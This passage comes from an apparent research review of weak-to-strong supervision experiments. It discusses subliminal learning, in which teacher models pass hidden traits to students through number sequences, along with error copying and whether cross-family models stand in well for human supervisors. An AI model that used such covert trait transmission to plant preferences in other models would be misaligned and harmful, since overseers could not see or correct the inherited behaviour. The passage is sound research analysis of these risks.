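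Matching students on their starting accuracy would not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when training rewarded right answers. A better guide may be how easily a linear classifier can read the right answers from a student's internal activity. Yao and colleagues found that this measure closely tracked weak-to-strong performance across Pythia checkpoints on a harmlessness dataset (R² of about 0.90).

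Controls also need several runs, because a single lucky one could make a useful supervisor look as if it added nothing. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%.

The control matters less when both supervisors teach the same student, because it subtracts the same amount from both gains and leaves their order unchanged. The balanced comparisons of Gemma, Qwen and Llama therefore remain informative about family without a control, although they can't show how much of each gain came from the supervisor. Contamination could still distort them if a supervisor and student from the same family had memorised the same questions, since the supervisor would then have less to add.

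### Subliminal learning

Shared starting weights are a closer form of ancestry than shared data. They matter greatly in subliminal learning, which is how a Qwen model passed on a love of cats through number sequences in the earlier experiment. Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 using the same basic design, in which a prompt gave the teacher its trait and the student trained only on the teacher's numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B.

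Their attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, and they offered a mathematical reason. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same weights, and J describes how a small change in those weights changes the outputs. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ_T, so its outputs change by about J·Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, using squared error, its weights move by

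Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. It may still not acquire the trait, because the overlap may be tiny. If the two models start with different weights, the student can move away from the teacher, because its step also reflects every other difference between them.

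### Later tests of the shared-weights condition

Subliminal learning neither requires shared weights nor always occurs with them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but did not find it in Ministral, even though teacher and student shared a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the weights, data and model size separately. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, then measured how much more likely students became to name it after training on numbers the teachers generated.

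The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia 160M model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
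| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, but transfer is far stronger when teacher and student are the same model. Shared data can also matter. Among OLMo 1B models, 48% of students exceeded all controls when they shared only the pretraining corpus with their teacher, compared with 37% when they shared only the starting weights and 37% when they shared neither. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary training might produce weaker transfer.

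*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between families. It trained OLMo and Qwen students on numbers generated by teachers from the other family with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. The largest increase was for dogs, which the OLMo student named in 13.2% of its answers, up from 11.9%. The result may differ from Tang and colleagues' because these models were larger and had gone through post-training, or because Tang and colleagues searched a wider range of training settings.

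The form of the teaching data also matters. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between architectures through ordinary text, and suggests that numbers may transmit traits unusually poorly. When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on a teacher's token probabilities, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the different model taught the preference more effectively than a copy of the student's own base model did. Much of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities included those of animal names. With those names removed, almost nothing passed from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one.

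### What this implies for same-family pairs

Models of different sizes in one family do not normally share starting weights, since their weight matrices have different shapes. The closest match in the table to an ordinary same-family pair is Pythia 160M and 410M, and transfer between them was about as weak as transfer between Pythia and OLMo. Subliminal learning therefore gives little reason to expect a small Qwen supervisor to influence a larger Qwen student much more than a Llama supervisor would. A small model made by cutting down the larger one would be an exception, because the two would share some weights.

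Yes-or-no labels also carry much less information than long lists of numbers or full token probabilities. A student trained on written solutions or chat replies is exposed to far more of its supervisor's habits, and may adopt them even if it comes from a different model family.

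## Is a supervisor from another family a better stand-in for a human?

A supervisor from another family is probably only a slightly better stand-in for a human. A person shares no weights, architecture or tokenizer with the student, and a supervisor from another family is closer to that than a smaller version of the student is. But people make different mistakes from language models in general, and changing the model family does little to reproduce that difference. How easily the student can learn a person's mistakes may also matter more than how similar those mistakes are to its own.

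### Two limits of the original experiments

Burns and colleagues named two reasons why their experiments might make weak supervision look better than it will be with people.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. A student that can predict its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, can fit the labels by imitating the supervisor instead of working out the truth. Today's students have had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small models.

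They call the second problem pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in SciQ had very probably appeared in the students' pretraining data in some form, along with good human answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out something the students had already seen people do. Human text contains no examples of superhuman abilities, so those may be harder to elicit. The experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoids this problem because DINO had never seen a category label. The two DINO students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

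A supervisor from another family removes neither limit, because both depend on what the student learned in pretraining.

### What students do with errors they can copy

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though training rewarded imitation and larger models have more capacity for it. The confidence loss reduced copying further. Where it worked best, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they were correct, which on yes-or-no questions means they copied fewer than half of the errors.

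That is reassuring only if people's errors are equally hard to copy. To find out what happens when errors are easy to copy, the researchers built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the supervisor and student were linear classifiers that used the internal features a GPT-4-family model produced for SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained it on true labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels, because no feature predicts a random flip. When they added random flips to a linear supervisor's labels, the student removed most of the random errors and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels.

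Another experiment kept the number of errors the same but changed which questions had them, such as the longest questions or those the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely depending on where the errors were. Students quickly learned the errors on long questions, but when errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading the answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

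Sharing a model family with the supervisor seems to have little influence on how easily a student copies its errors. In the balanced grid of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, students resisted the errors of a supervisor from another family no better than those of a supervisor from their own.

### What a separate origin adds

The argument for cross-family pairs is that a supervisor from another family, like a human, doesn't share the errors that a common origin would give it and the student. If students gain more from supervisors whose errors differ from theirs, as Goel and colleagues found, same-family experiments could underestimate how much people can teach them.

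However, a supervisor from another family is only partly independent of the student. Developers train nearly all large language models on similar text, and the errors of capable models from different companies are becoming more alike. Small models also fail for different reasons than people. A small model may lack the capacity to represent a task, while a person may be tired, careless or misinformed.

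A human supervisor is also somewhat related to the student, because people wrote most of the text it learned from, including their common misconceptions and the arguments for them. The student may therefore have learned a lot about the mistakes people make, even on questions it answers correctly.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

The oldest evidence comes from vision. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 image networks with ten people on three kinds of altered picture: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, whatever the networks' architecture. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero for two of the three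 kinds of picture. The networks were all trained on the same photographs, so they resemble language models from different families, which differ in design but are trained on much of the same text.

Recent multimodal models show a similar pattern. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four models could detect synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, which images a model judged correctly had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 with the other models' results, but only 0.26 to 0.34 with people's. Some of the human results may rest on a single judgement per image, which would add noise and lower the correlations with people. Even so, the difference is much larger than the 0.14 difference between same-family and cross-family pairs in *Hidden Clones*.

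People and models look more alike in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios to complete. In one, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often answer "warmer". People were right 71% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B preferred the right answer. This figure overstates the similarity, because Gemma 4 12B fitted the human data best of all the models, and averages hide differences between individual questions. Within topics, the similarity was only moderate.

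In the same study, when a second group of 70 people were asked questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes (a correlation of 0.60 between the two attempts) and would even justify their wrong answers. Many human errors are therefore systematic. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched the human pattern of answers less well than Gemma, which scored only 61%. A very capable student may therefore share few of its human supervisors' mistakes at the start.

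Other comparisons also give a mixed picture:

- *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people make similar kinds of reasoning error, but that order effects are weaker and less consistent in models.
- *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and models are positively correlated, strongly on one set of questions and more modestly on another. Prompting models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.
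- *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) suggests that the wrong options that tempt people also mislead multimodal models, mainly on harder problems.
- *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", whereas GPT-4o often answered "torch".

People and models find many of the same things difficult overall, but a model can be a poor guide to which mistakes a person will make on individual items. In direct comparisons, two models resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

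### Experiments with human labels

Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. With true labels, a language model reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for five human annotators. With 48 human-labelled examples in its prompt instead, the model did not reach its full ability. But those labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing, and the model did not train on them, so almost any supervisor would have failed under these conditions.

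The same researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. It reached 65.5% accuracy with labels from crowd workers, 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o and 68.0% with labels it had generated itself. GPT-4o, a model from another family, could thus replace the crowd workers with almost no loss of accuracy, although it is hardly a weak supervisor. The student trained on its labels may still have made different mistakes from the one trained on human labels. The answer key was a majority vote of four people, so any mistake that most people share would count as correct.

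In another test with examples in the prompt, Llama's own labels worked much better than true labels with the same number of random errors. So random errors are not always the least harmful kind. A student can average them out over thousands of training examples, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but perhaps not over the far fewer that fit in a prompt.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared human labels with a weak model's. They trained OPT-125M, a very small model, on one part of a set of crowd-worker preferences and had it label the rest. They then trained students on either its labels or the original human labels for the same replies. A separate reward model scored Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all from other families than the supervisor, higher when they were trained on OPT-125M's labels. When GPT-4 compared the two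 versions of the Llama and Mistral students, it rated them about equally good, but the comparison used 100 prompts per student and could have missed a difference of several points.

Where the small model and the crowd workers disagreed, the small model had chosen the better reply nearly half the time, probably because it learned what the workers' judgements had in common but not all of their individual mistakes. If so, it would also have passed on any bias that most of them shared. The experiment shows that a small model can replace crowd workers in this role, but it doesn't show how a student responds to people's systematic errors.

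Chess provides evidence about individual slips. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on games between people rated up to a set limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. This works like a majority vote, in which different players' blunders cancel out but a mistake that most players make would win. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found that the method fails when the games are less diverse.

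### How human errors would change the results

Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate, the ceiling is 88%, and the student gets 95% of the supervisor's correct items right. These items contribute 76 points to the student's accuracy (0.95 × 80). The rest depends on how many of the supervisor's errors it copies:

| Share of errors copied | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 84% | 0.5 |
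| 80% | 80% | 0.0 |

Goel and colleagues' average results imply that their students copied roughly 60% of their supervisors' errors. If people make errors that differ from the student's and are hard for it to learn, human supervision could be nearer the top row. Same-family experiments would then understate what human supervisors can achieve. Cross-family experiments might too, because even models from different families are more like each other than like people.

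If students find people's errors easy to predict, the result would be nearer the bottom row, and even cross-family experiments would be too optimistic. There is some reason to expect this. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained language models on synthetic examples of reasoning errors, which made them better at predicting the wrong answer that a pupil with a particular misconception would give. Studdiford and Lupyan found that models' human-like answers depend mainly on neurons that respond to the specific content of a scenario, so models already have some of the features needed to reproduce such mistakes.

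A student's errors can differ from its supervisor's even when the student could quickly learn to imitate them. For example, a student may know that the soup gets colder and also know that people tend to say "warmer". Its errors before training would be very unlike its supervisor's, so the pattern Goel and colleagues found would predict a large gain. Yet the student could learn to give the human answer within a few examples. Measures such as CAPA would not detect this risk because they compare only answers.

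Using several human supervisors would not fully solve the problem. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Finding a shared misconception requires some true labels, or further assumptions about how the supervisors make judgements.

A direct test would collect labels from non-experts on questions with known answers. It would then train three copies of the same student, one on the human labels and the other two on equally accurate labels from a same-family model and a cross-family model. All the labels should be plain answers, since people do not usually supply probabilities. Counting how many of its supervisor's errors each student repeats would show which model is the better stand-in for a human, and whether either is a good one.
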